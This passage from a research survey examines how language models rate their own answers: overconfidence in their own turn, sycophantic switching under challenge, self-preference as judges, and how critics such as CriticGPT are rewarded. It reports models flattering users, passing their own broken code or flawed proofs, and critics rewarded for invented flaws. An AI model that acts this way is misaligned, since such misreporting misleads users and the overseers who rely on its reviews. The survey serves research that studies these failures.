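A positive gap means the model was more confident in the answer when it appeared in the model's own turn. The gaps varied a lot between models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two methods that rely on the model's stated confidence gave gaps of about 2 points, while in Qwen3 30B they gave gaps of 35 and 46 points.

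The researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn as if it were the model's own answer, so at least three of them were answers the model would not have picked. The models were still too confident in them. The probabilities they gave for the four options should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message. The bias seems to depend more on the format of the conversation than on whether the model would have picked the answer itself.

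The effect also appeared on school mathematics problems, where the models wrote their own answers instead of being given planted ones. The average gap there was between 10 and 20 points, depending on the method.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that sycophancy would produce the opposite result, making a model more confident in answers from the user. That is true, but their test gave the model little reason to be sycophantic, because the user's message presented the text as a "multiple-choice question (with answer)" and didn't say that the user believed the answer. The closing question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so both the answer's position and the question's wording indicated whose answer it was.

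They suggest pasting a model's answer into a fresh user message before asking how likely it is to be right, and this is still good advice. The models' confidence was closer to their accuracy when the answer was presented this way, which also indicates that they had been overrating their own answers, not underrating the user's.

### What a stated confidence measures

A model that says it is 90% sure may be reporting its commitment to an answer more than its chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. The models later saw each answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

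If a model's stated confidence reflected only the chance of being correct, it should predict whether the model later gives or holds back an answer mainly because models hold back answers that are likely to be wrong. Kumaran paired answers the model gave with answers it held back, and calculated how often the given answer had the higher confidence. He also paired right answers with wrong ones, and calculated how often the right answer had the higher confidence. The first figure was 16 percentage points higher on average, so stated confidence predicted the model's choice better than it predicted correctness. For confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer options, there was no reliable difference.

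This could still happen if stated confidence were a rough estimate of correctness and the models withheld answers whose confidence fell below some cut-off. So Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. In the four models without a reasoning stage, the remainder predicted which answers the model would give to the user, but distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after answering, before any prompt had mentioned the later choice, also predicted that choice very well.

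Stated confidence therefore seems to measure partly how ready a model is to stand by its answer. The gaps of 18 and 27 points above may reflect a greater readiness to stand by an answer in the model's own turn, more than a belief that it is true. This is less of a problem for the two-turn experiment because it used the probabilities of the options. Kumaran's 2026 experiment always showed models their own answers, so it didn't test whether they would be equally ready to stand by someone else's.

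### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

If labelling an answer as the model's own affects its confidence this much, a false label might make the model defend an answer it had rejected. In people, this is called choice blindness. When experimenters secretly swap the photograph a person chose for one they rejected, many people explain why they preferred the rejected face.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot replies. When he swapped their choice for the other reply, they failed to notice 91% of the time. He then had 15 models make the same kind of choice, told each one that it had preferred the reply it had rejected, and asked what made that reply stronger.

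Nine of the models almost never accepted the false statement, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The conversation still contained each model's original choice and reasons, which were enough to show that the statement was false. When the first turn contained only the chosen letter, without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement.

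Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by matching text rather than by monitoring their own choices. This may be right, but a model that explains the strengths of the wrong reply may just be following the instruction in the message. Either way, the result limits what "own answer" can mean for these models, because when only a bare letter linked DeepSeek-R1 to its choice, a polite mistake by the user could undo that choice about half the time.

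Models gave in much more often to open disagreement. In another condition, the message correctly stated the model's choice, then said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% among the thirteen models that received the right prompts. The message gave no reasons, so this was sycophancy, and it was strong even in models that had reliably corrected the false statement.

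### "Are you sure?"

Choosing between two chatbot replies is a matter of taste, so a user's opinion may be a fair reason to reconsider. A model has more grounds for defending a business decision. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, July 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini recommended a price for a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. On their own, they recommended about $64 and $57, respectively.

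The researchers then challenged each recommendation by asking "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and saying that someone had suggested another price. This person or organisation ranged from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey. After one challenge, Claude switched to exactly the suggested price in 99.6% of conversations when that price was $52 and in 63.6% when it was $100. GPT-5.4 Mini switched to a price about 20% below its usual one in 25.9% of conversations, and to $90 in 0.8%.

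After up to five challenges, Claude had adopted even a price of $160 for the shirt in 83.4% of conversations. It had adopted $10, which is below cost, in only 13.0%, and it never adopted $1,000. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48. After it was told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to that price and gave a new explanation of why the shirt belonged in the luxury market.

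Cohen and Hage-Youssef, like Kim and Torr, use "confirmation bias" to mean yielding to the prompt. In their most relevant comparison, the same suggestion came before Claude had recommended anything, and Claude adopted $52 only 23.2% of the time and $100 almost never. So Claude was far easier to sway after it had recommended a price than before.

This result doesn't establish reversed confirmation bias, although it looks like the reverse of Gemma's attachment to its visible answers. The later message also expressed doubt, which the earlier one did not, and Claude might have given up any price after such a challenge. Nobody challenged a price that Claude believed to be a colleague's, so the experiment can't show that Claude was harsher on its own price.

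The challenge also combines doubt with a specific alternative. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the two and found that, for short factual answers, almost all of the effect came from stating the alternative. The words "Are you sure?" may therefore contribute less to the effect than the pricing study suggests. Some yielding is also reasonable, since a price from an experienced consultant could count as weak evidence, but an intern's price that is more than three times the model's own hardly justifies a complete reversal.

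### Does RLHF cause it?

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may teach models to defer to others, which would explain the overreaction to opposing advice. But they note that a model that simply deferred should also overreact to agreement, and the models they tested barely did. They recommend testing models without RLHF, which they did not do.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) later made part of that comparison, testing base models, which have only learned to predict text, against versions with further training. When a user challenged an answer without giving a reason, the base models largely kept it, except on one set of two-option questions. Every further-trained version gave up its answer more often than its base model did. But further training also made models favour their chosen answers by a wider margin when nobody challenged them. Further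 training therefore seems to strengthen both tendencies, which fits the strange combination in the two-turn experiment.

Further training includes more than RLHF. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and later uses people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage. In judgments about moral dilemmas, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B were already highly sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, and training on preferences added only a few percentage points. These tests measured agreement with users rather than a model's tendency to keep its earlier answer, but the results make it harder to blame preferences alone.

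Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models' confidence was further from their accuracy than the base versions' was, by 13 points on average. They treated instruction tuning as a single step, so this evidence on overconfidence also doesn't separate the effect of imitation from that of feedback.

It may not make sense to look for an ownership effect in a base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) had to drop the words "I" and "you" from its prompts for base models, because models only learn in later training that "you" refers to them. A better test of RLHF would be to take two identical copies of a supervised fine-tuned model, train only one on preferences, and repeat the two-turn experiment on both, crediting each answer first to the model and then to another. No published experiment appears to have done this.

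## Whether models criticise their own work less than the same work by others

A model that is overconfident in an answer may still find the answer's faults when asked to review it. Suppose the model that recommended the roundabout also estimated its cost, and the town asks it to check the estimate. The estimate can be the model's own in three senses. The model may actually have written it, even if the prompt doesn't include this information. The estimate may appear in the conversation as one of the model's earlier replies. Or the prompt may state that the model wrote it.

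An experimenter can vary each of these separately, for example by pasting the model's own estimate into a user's message without naming the author, or by putting a consultant's estimate in the model's turn. Whether models judge their own work more leniently depends on which of these the experimenter changes. Most of the experiments ask for a score or a choice between two texts, so they measure how lenient a model is, not how strong an objection it could write.

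### Judging its own work without a label

Research on this question began with models acting as judges. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that, when comparing news summaries, models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu et al., 2024) reported that this self-preference grows when a model revises its output using its own feedback.

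A judge may also prefer its own text because the text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own responses with reference scores, used as a proxy for the responses' real quality, and counts only the excess as bias.

Roytburg and colleagues split a judge's excess votes for itself into two parts. Let $a$ be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better than a rival's. Let $u$ be the probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and $m$ the same probability when it is better. The judge then votes for itself too often by

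$$(1-a)\,u - a\,(1-m)$$

The first term counts the judge's votes for its own answers when they are worse, and the second counts the votes it fails to give them when they are better. The two can offset each other. Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 70% of questions, with $u = 0.4$ and $m = 0.9$. Its answers gain 12 percentage points of undeserved votes and lose 7 points of deserved ones. The judge appears to overrate its own answers by only 5 points, although it votes for 40% of the worse ones.

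Roytburg and colleagues therefore look only at $u$, and subtract how often the judge votes for other models' losing answers. They re-examined earlier findings across 16 models and nine sets of questions, and only 51% remained statistically significant after this correction. Some of the other findings may still be real, because a few rest on very little data. For example, Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers to mathematics problems by 9 percentage points, but with only 29 such answers the difference narrowly missed significance.

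Some of the surviving effects are large. On MMLU, the corrected bias was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 3 points for the smallest Qwen model. The results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only other models' answers that contained the same mistake, which suggests that the large effects don't arise just because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing than a weak model's.

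The news summaries gave the opposite result. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own losing summaries about half the time, but for other models' losing summaries 67% to 70% of the time. GPT-5 had decided which summaries lost, and a judge that votes for the losing summary 70% of the time evidently disagrees with those decisions. The result may reflect reversed bias, in the same task that made self-preference well known, or the other models' summaries may have been better by GPT-4's standards.

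### Blind spots in checking code

Programs are easier to judge objectively, because tests show whether they work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* had twelve models read programs and predict whether each would pass particular tests. Among the tests that programs failed, the researchers compared how often each model wrongly predicted a pass for its own programs and for those of unrelated models.

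GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed programs about 20 times as often as other models' failed programs. Overall, 97% of its verdicts were correct, so general incompetence doesn't explain the gap. Among programs that the twelve judges found about equally hard, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups where GPT-5 wrongly passed any of its own failures. This suggests that the gap is not only due to good programmers making subtler mistakes, which are harder to spot.

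These prompts didn't say who wrote the program, and the program wasn't in GPT-5's own turn. GPT-5 may have recognised its own style and judged the program more leniently. It is at least as likely that GPT-5 misread the problem both when writing the program and when judging it. In that case it would also pass another model's program with the same misreading, and the effect would not depend on who wrote the program. The result is equally bad for someone who relies on a model to check its own code, whichever explanation is right.

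### Choosing between equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for quality by comparing only answers that were about equally good. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5-chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten, and they treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other.

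Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing its own answer. A choice counted only if the model made it with the answers in both orders. Yang, Hu and colleagues subtracted how often the same model chose a given answer when neither was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, choosing its own answers 74% of the time, against a comparison rate of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, choosing its own 19% of the time, against a comparison rate of 42%.

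The second result is not necessarily reversed confirmation bias. Suppose that Claude writes short answers but, as a judge, prefers long ones. It would pass over its own answers in a blind comparison without recognising them. Yang, Hu and colleagues say that their subtraction removes a judge's general taste in style, but it would not correct for this, because it uses pairs that don't contain Claude's writing.

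The matching also depends on two model judges whose judgements may differ from Claude's. Three human experts who grouped answers of similar quality agreed with the matching on about 80% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports an overall self-preference of 12 points for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, but more than 30 points on each of the three task types that make up 86% of the questions.

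*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model judges, measures how much more a judge favours a related model's responses than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. This removes tastes that model judges share, but not those peculiar to one judge.

### Putting the work in the model's own turn

Using a fixed text avoids these problems because its quality stays the same wherever it appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches (code changes) for bugs in real software projects, then rate how correct each patch was on a ten-point scale. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked.

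Each patch stayed the same across three arrangements, but its place in the conversation changed. In the baseline, the patch was in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second, it was in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the third, the model had written and rated the patch in a single reply.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model gave the rating in the same reply in which it wrote the patch. In these two settings, ratings rose mainly for broken patches.

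Authorship alone did not cause this, because GPT-5 had also written the patches it rated in the fresh conversation. Position alone was not enough either, because when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the figure stayed at 99% even if the patch appeared in Claude's turn. Across the models, ratings rose most when a model had written the patch and also saw it in its own turn. In the paper's other tests, mostly of how risky models consider particular actions, models were generally more lenient towards actions in their own turn, though not every model was.

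This result differs from that of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that models were overconfident even in planted answers they would not have chosen. The length of the text may explain the difference, since a patch of many lines is more likely to look unfamiliar than a multiple-choice option.

The size of the effect matters to anyone who tests a model as a reviewer before using it. Developers often run such tests on a fixed collection of other models' work, where asking for a review in the same conversation looks harmless. The leniency appears only once the model reviews its own patches. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' remedy of pasting the text into a fresh user message works here too.

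### Noticing an error without mentioning it

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether models point out a specific mistake, which is closer to criticism than a rating is. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning as it worked on a problem. They kept only problems where the model carried on without correcting the claim. The model then had to check its reasoning and name any mistake.

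In the baseline, the false claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other conditions, it also appeared, word for word, in a user's message, in the output of a tool, or in a block marked as the system's memory. A model judge checked whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim. The table gives the share of replies that did, for five of the twelve combinations of model and task.

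| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated by the user | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 93% |

At least one of the outside sources raised the rate significantly in ten of the twelve combinations, although each had only 30 problems. The other two already had high baseline rates (67% and 77%).

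To test whether the repetition itself had drawn attention to the error, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning. The rate rose by only 7 points. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 17% to 3%.

However, the models' final answers hardly changed. The models often recalculated the correct value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to explicitly reject part of their own reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a false statement in a new message invites a reply, while one in the model's own notes can be replaced without comment.

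Neither explanation requires the model to favour its own work. The effect could still weaken an essay the model writes against its own answer, if the model works around a flaw without stating it. The baseline rates can't be taken as typical, because the researchers planted the errors and chose problems where the model had already failed to correct the claim.

### What a label adds

In a separate test, Khullar and colleagues left patches in the user's message and changed only whether the prompt attributed them to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. These patches had security flaws, and models rated their risk instead of their correctness. Each model's average ratings under the different labels were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Placing the patch in the turn of the model that had written it lowered the risk ratings far more.

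Khullar and colleagues conclude that the bias appears only when the conversation implies that the model wrote the work. A label naming the model as the author is a single sentence, which the model may doubt or ignore because nothing else in the conversation supports it. The model has much more practice with its own turns, because developers train it on conversations where those turns contain what it said earlier.

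Chae and colleagues found a clear effect of labels across 4,800 gradings. The gap of 0.43 points between the "own" and "other" labels is 7% of the range of their 1-to-7 scale, while half a point out of ten is 5%. Khullar and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a label effect not much smaller than the one Chae and colleagues measured. The two teams disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether it is worth worrying about.

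All ten of Chae and colleagues' judges gave selections higher grades when they were labelled as the judge's own work than when they were labelled as another model's. Compared with their grades for unlabelled selections, six judges raised the grades of "own" work and lowered those of "other" work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, like Claude Opus 4.7, reliably changed only the grades of "own" work. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered "other" work by more, so it would be misleading to report only that the label made it harsher on its own work.

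Labelling work as a judge's own can have a very different effect from real authorship. Without labels, Qwen3.6-35B graded its own selections 0.90 points lower than other models' selections. With labels, it graded work labelled as its own 0.65 points higher, the largest such preference of any judge. Its lower grades without labels probably reflect poor selections, because other judges also tended to mark them down. Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern, grading its own selections 0.67 points lower without labels and work labelled as its own 0.32 points higher.

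### Cases where models were harsher on their own work

The clearest case of a label making models harsher comes from Chae and colleagues, whose model judges gave research proposals lower marks for feasibility when the proposals were labelled as the judges' own, though they gave them higher marks overall. The p-value for feasibility was 0.016, which is not very convincing given that the researchers tested five criteria. If the effect is real, it could mean that a model favours its own idea but gives more weight to the difficulty of carrying it out.

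Judges grading without labels also rated their own story selections 0.13 points lower for originality, after adjusting for quality and strictness. This effect disappeared when the analysis allowed the size of the bias to vary between judges.

In Khullar and colleagues' test with essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models rated the essays as more harmful, on average, when the conversation presented them as the model's own. The essays were the same in every condition, and none came from the models rating them. These increases ranged from 0.15 points on a ten-point scale for GPT-5-mini to 2.42 points for Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the essays 0.74 points less harmful when they were presented as its own.

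This result fits the definition of reversed bias better than the others, because the text was fixed and only its apparent author changed. But the effect may be specific to harmful text. Developers train models not to write harmful things, so a model that finds a questionable essay in its own turn may condemn the essay to distance itself from it. It has less reason to do this with an ordinary mistake in a cost estimate. The model may also have recognised that it would not have written the essay.

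Some models were also harsher on their own work in medical conversations. In the rubric study, judges checked chatbot replies against a list of criteria, such as whether a reply told the patient to seek emergency care. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly ruled in favour of its own replies 0.71 times as often as it wrongly ruled in favour of unrelated models' replies. The figure was 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout and 1.54 for GPT-5. This evidence is weaker than that from the programming test, because the verdicts treated as correct came from a majority vote of five models, including Llama 4 Maverick.

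### Two models that scored themselves below their peers' scores

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of models that seem to judge their own work harshly. Five models each described five levels of risk that different kinds of business, from supermarkets to betting sites, pose to a payment network. Each model then scored all five sets of descriptions out of ten, repeating this ten times for each set. In one condition the prompt named the author, and in the other it used labels such as "Expert 1".

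The researchers compared each model's score for its own work with the average of the other four models' scores for that work. They also had 26 experts from the payments industry score the descriptions without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Score for own work | Compared with other models, authors named | Compared with other models, authors hidden | Compared with experts, authors named |
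|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.08 | −0.31 | −0.16 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | +0.77 | +0.56 | +1.14 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored their own work lower than the other models did, but close to the experts' scores. They look self-critical only in comparison with more generous judges. On this measure, the five judges' differences for any one text always add up to zero, so if some judges are generous, others come out negative even when their scores are accurate. The experts' averages are uncertain by about a quarter of a point, so neither model's score for its own work clearly differs from the experts' average.

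The two models were also about as strict with each other as with themselves. Claude scored GPT-5.1's work 0.33 below the other models' average, almost the same gap as for its own work. GPT-5.1 gave Claude 9.02, about 0.38 below the other models' average, a slightly larger gap than for its own work.

Claude was no harsher on its own work when the prompt named the authors. It scored that work 0.20 above the experts' average whether or not the names were hidden. The difference between its score and the other models' scores grew from −0.16 to −0.31 because the other models scored Claude's work higher when they saw its name. GPT-5.1 scored its own work slightly higher when it saw its own name, 8.80 compared with 8.72.

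So neither model shows reversed confirmation bias here, and both probably apply a stricter standard to everyone. Each model contributed only one set of descriptions, so even that conclusion is tentative.

### Does self-critique training explain it?

Wang and colleagues suggest that Claude's low scores may come from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and revise its own drafts. For GPT-5.1, they suggest the cause may be RLHF that rewards caution and penalises overconfidence. Their experiment didn't vary how any model was trained, so it didn't test either explanation.

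Claude did not mark itself down by more than it marked down GPT-5.1, or by more when it could see its name. This suggests that training on its own drafts did not teach it to distrust its own work in particular. Training could have taught Claude to hold all work to a high standard, which would fit the scores but would make it strict rather than biased. RLHF is an even less likely explanation for the difference between the models, since Google also used it to train Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the most generous to itself.

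The suggestion also doesn't fit the results across models. The nine models that preferred others' answers in Yang, Hu and colleagues' experiment came from six developers, including Meta, Mistral and Tencent. DeepSeek's V3.2 favoured its own answers by 23 points, while its R1 favoured other models' answers by 10, so a company's general approach to training doesn't determine whether its models prefer their own answers.

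Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour also varies by task. On everyday requests, it usually chose other answers over its own. On programming tests, it wrongly marked its own failed answers as passes 1.8 times as often as it did those of unrelated models. It showed no clear preference in the medical conversations. Its leniency on the programming tests suggests that self-critique training did not make it harsh on its own work in general, since harshness should have been most useful there.

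## How rewarding a model for finding flaws changes what it writes

Wang and colleagues suggested that self-criticism under Constitutional AI might explain Claude's low scores for its own work, but Anthropic's first published version of the method never rewards the criticism. Other developers do reward criticism, and their rewards differ in how heavily they penalise invented faults. The size of that penalty probably affects what the critic writes more than practice at criticising does.

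### Self-criticism without a reward for it

*Constitutional AI* (2022) starts with a model that already follows instructions and gives it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. In one example, someone wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then gets a prewritten instruction to identify specific ways its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy, then gets another instruction to rewrite the reply. Anthropic collected four rounds of criticism and revision for each of about 183,000 prompts, picking one of 16 versions of the instructions at random each time.

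Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies, together with ordinary helpful ones. It didn't train the model on the critiques. In a later stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the replies that another model judged less harmful, again without any reward for criticism. The finished model therefore learned to write the improved draft straight away. It may have acquired high standards in the process, but this procedure gave it no practice in attacking its own answers. (Anthropic may train its current models differently.)

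The instruction to identify specific harms leaves little room to reply that there are none. The researchers read critiques by their largest model and found that some were reasonable but many were inaccurate or overstated. So a prompt can produce over-criticism without any reward for it. The inaccurate critiques did little damage, because the revised replies were still generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did almost as well when they revised their replies without critiquing them first.

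### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to imitate human critiques of summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. The models had to name a flaw even if the summary was perfect, although a separate score estimated whether there was anything to criticise.

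Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic with a reward instead of by imitation. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. Its abilities are now only of historical interest, but few developers have documented how they trained a critic in such detail.

Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They could also run an existing critic on the code, and the researchers asked them to use bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Inserting bugs also gave everyone a known flaw to check for. This mattered because contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse.

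After inserting the bugs, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed any serious problem, or contained a nitpick or a fake problem. The contractor also gave each an overall rating and was told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques.

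OpenAI then trained CriticGPT by ordinary RLHF, with a reward model fitted to these overall ratings. The reward therefore depended on more than the number of bugs reported. An invented bug lowered it to the extent that contractors gave lower ratings to critiques with invented bugs and the reward model learned to do the same.

OpenAI added a search that runs whenever CriticGPT reviews code. Each critique consists of passages quoted from the code, with a comment on each. The search forces the model to begin a quotation, samples four continuations, and keeps the two with the highest rewards. It extends each of these in four more ways, and repeats this until it has 28 critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

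$$\text{reward model's score} + k \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

If $k$ is 0.5, a critique with one more comment is chosen if the extra comment lowers the reward model's score by less than 0.5. A higher $k$ produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. OpenAI could therefore adjust this balance without retraining the critic, although McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for checking training data. Their usual setting gave four comments on average.

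### What CriticGPT got right and wrong

In blind comparisons, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to a human reviewer's 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs. On code with inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs.

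The critic also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another contractor read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. Some contractors may also have agreed because the critique was persuasive. In the other 76% of cases, the contractor was not convinced that there was a serious problem, though some complaints may have been valid but minor.

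One sample critique by CriticGPT contains one valid criticism and some weak ones. The program was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those letters. CriticGPT correctly identified a way around this check, which was to use a similarly named folder. It also criticised the program for opening files as read-only, which the task hadn't ruled out, and suggested that this could create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other issues.

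CriticGPT invented fewer bugs and nitpicked less than ChatGPT, but did both more than people. Without the search, it was so cautious that it missed more naturally occurring problems than ChatGPT did. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, it made fewer false claims and caught more bugs. So rewarding criticism doesn't have to make a model over-critical, at least when the people giving feedback can recognise false alarms and mark them down.

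### When it pays to report a flaw

Suppose that a critic thinks an answer has a flaw with probability $p$. If it reports one, it earns $g$ when the flaw is real and loses $c$ when it isn't. If it says nothing, it earns nothing. Reporting a flaw pays on average if

$$pg - (1-p)c > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

With $g = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the bar is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%. A critic that reads 100 answers, each with a 10% chance of a flaw, therefore maximises its expected reward by reporting a flaw in all of them. On average, it gains 10 points for 10 real catches and loses 9 for 90 false alarms, a net gain of 1 point, even though its reviews are nearly useless. If the penalty for a false alarm equalled the reward for a catch, the bar would be 50%.

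Saying nothing can also have consequences. Suppose that a missed flaw costs $m$ and that correctly passing a sound answer earns $r$. The critic should then report a flaw if

$$p > \frac{c+r}{c+r+g+m}$$

A reward for passing sound answers therefore raises the threshold for reporting a flaw as much as an equal penalty for false alarms does, while a penalty for missed flaws lowers it. The formula shows which behaviour a reward encourages, though training won't find the best policy exactly and the critic's estimate of $p$ may be poor.

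The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Suppose a cost estimate for the roundabout has a 10% chance of containing an error. A critic that objects whenever that chance is above 9% will object whether the estimate is its own or a consultant's. It over-criticises everyone equally, so the ownership effect is zero.

### What could make the harshness specific to its own answers

A critic will be harsher on its own answers only if it assigns them a higher probability of being flawed or is penalised less for criticising them wrongly. Training could plausibly cause either, but this is still a hypothesis.

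A critic could learn to treat its own answers as worse than other people's if they had more flaws in its training examples. Suppose that 60% of its own answers contain a flaw, compared with 5% of other people's, and that it should object whenever the chance of a flaw is above 9%. With no other clues, it should object to all of its own answers and none of the others. This would be a sensible response to the training examples, but it would be reversed confirmation bias if the critic kept doing it on questions where its own answers were just as good as other people's.

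Developers have a reason to select flawed work written by models. McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers partly because many of the answers had no serious bugs and so were less useful for training. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in their experiments started from the same checkpoint, so the sabotaged code probably resembled CriticGPT's own writing. Saunders and colleagues trained models on critiques of model-written summaries.

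However, a critic that sees only flawed answers in its own style may learn only that answers usually have flaws. To become harsher on its own work than on others', it would also have to see better work by others and tell the two apart by a label, their place in the conversation or their style. CriticGPT received only a question and an answer to review. This harshness would also have to carry over from reviewing answers to writing essays for and against them.

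The penalty for a false alarm could differ too, because users may be annoyed when a model wrongly criticises their work, but hardly anyone minds when it wrongly criticises its own. If the penalty is 1 for a user's work and 0.1 for the model's own, the bars for reporting a flaw are 50% and 9%. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found some evidence that models treat users' work gently. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to have written the text.

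A model that is being polite about the user's answers could seem biased against its own. This politeness doesn't require critique training, and it shouldn't make the model gentler with an absent consultant, so experimenters should not use the user's answers as the comparison.

### Checking whether the reported flaws exist

Some newer reward schemes deal directly with false alarms. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for minor errors or 1 for a complete proof. At first, the grader's reward depended on how close its grade $s'$ was to an expert's grade $s$:

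$$1 - |s' - s|$$

A grader could give a flawed proof the correct grade and earn the full reward while describing flaws that weren't there. So the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported issues existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the reward by this model's score. The average score for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained just as accurate. Part of the increase may come from the grader learning to write reports that the checking model scores highly, since the same model supplied both the reward and the scores. But the checking model had learned from experts' scores of such reports, so some of the improvement is probably real.

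Shao and colleagues also trained a model to write proofs. Before they rewarded it for honest self-assessment, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. It had to write the proof and assess it in a single reply, which is also the arrangement in which Khullar and colleagues found GPT-5 worst at telling its working patches from its broken ones. The new reward was

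$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,q$$

Here $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gives itself, and $q$ is the quality of its self-assessment. The reward is zero if the reply isn't in the required format. The table shows the reward when $q$ is 1.

| | Writer calls the proof complete | Writer calls it fatally flawed |
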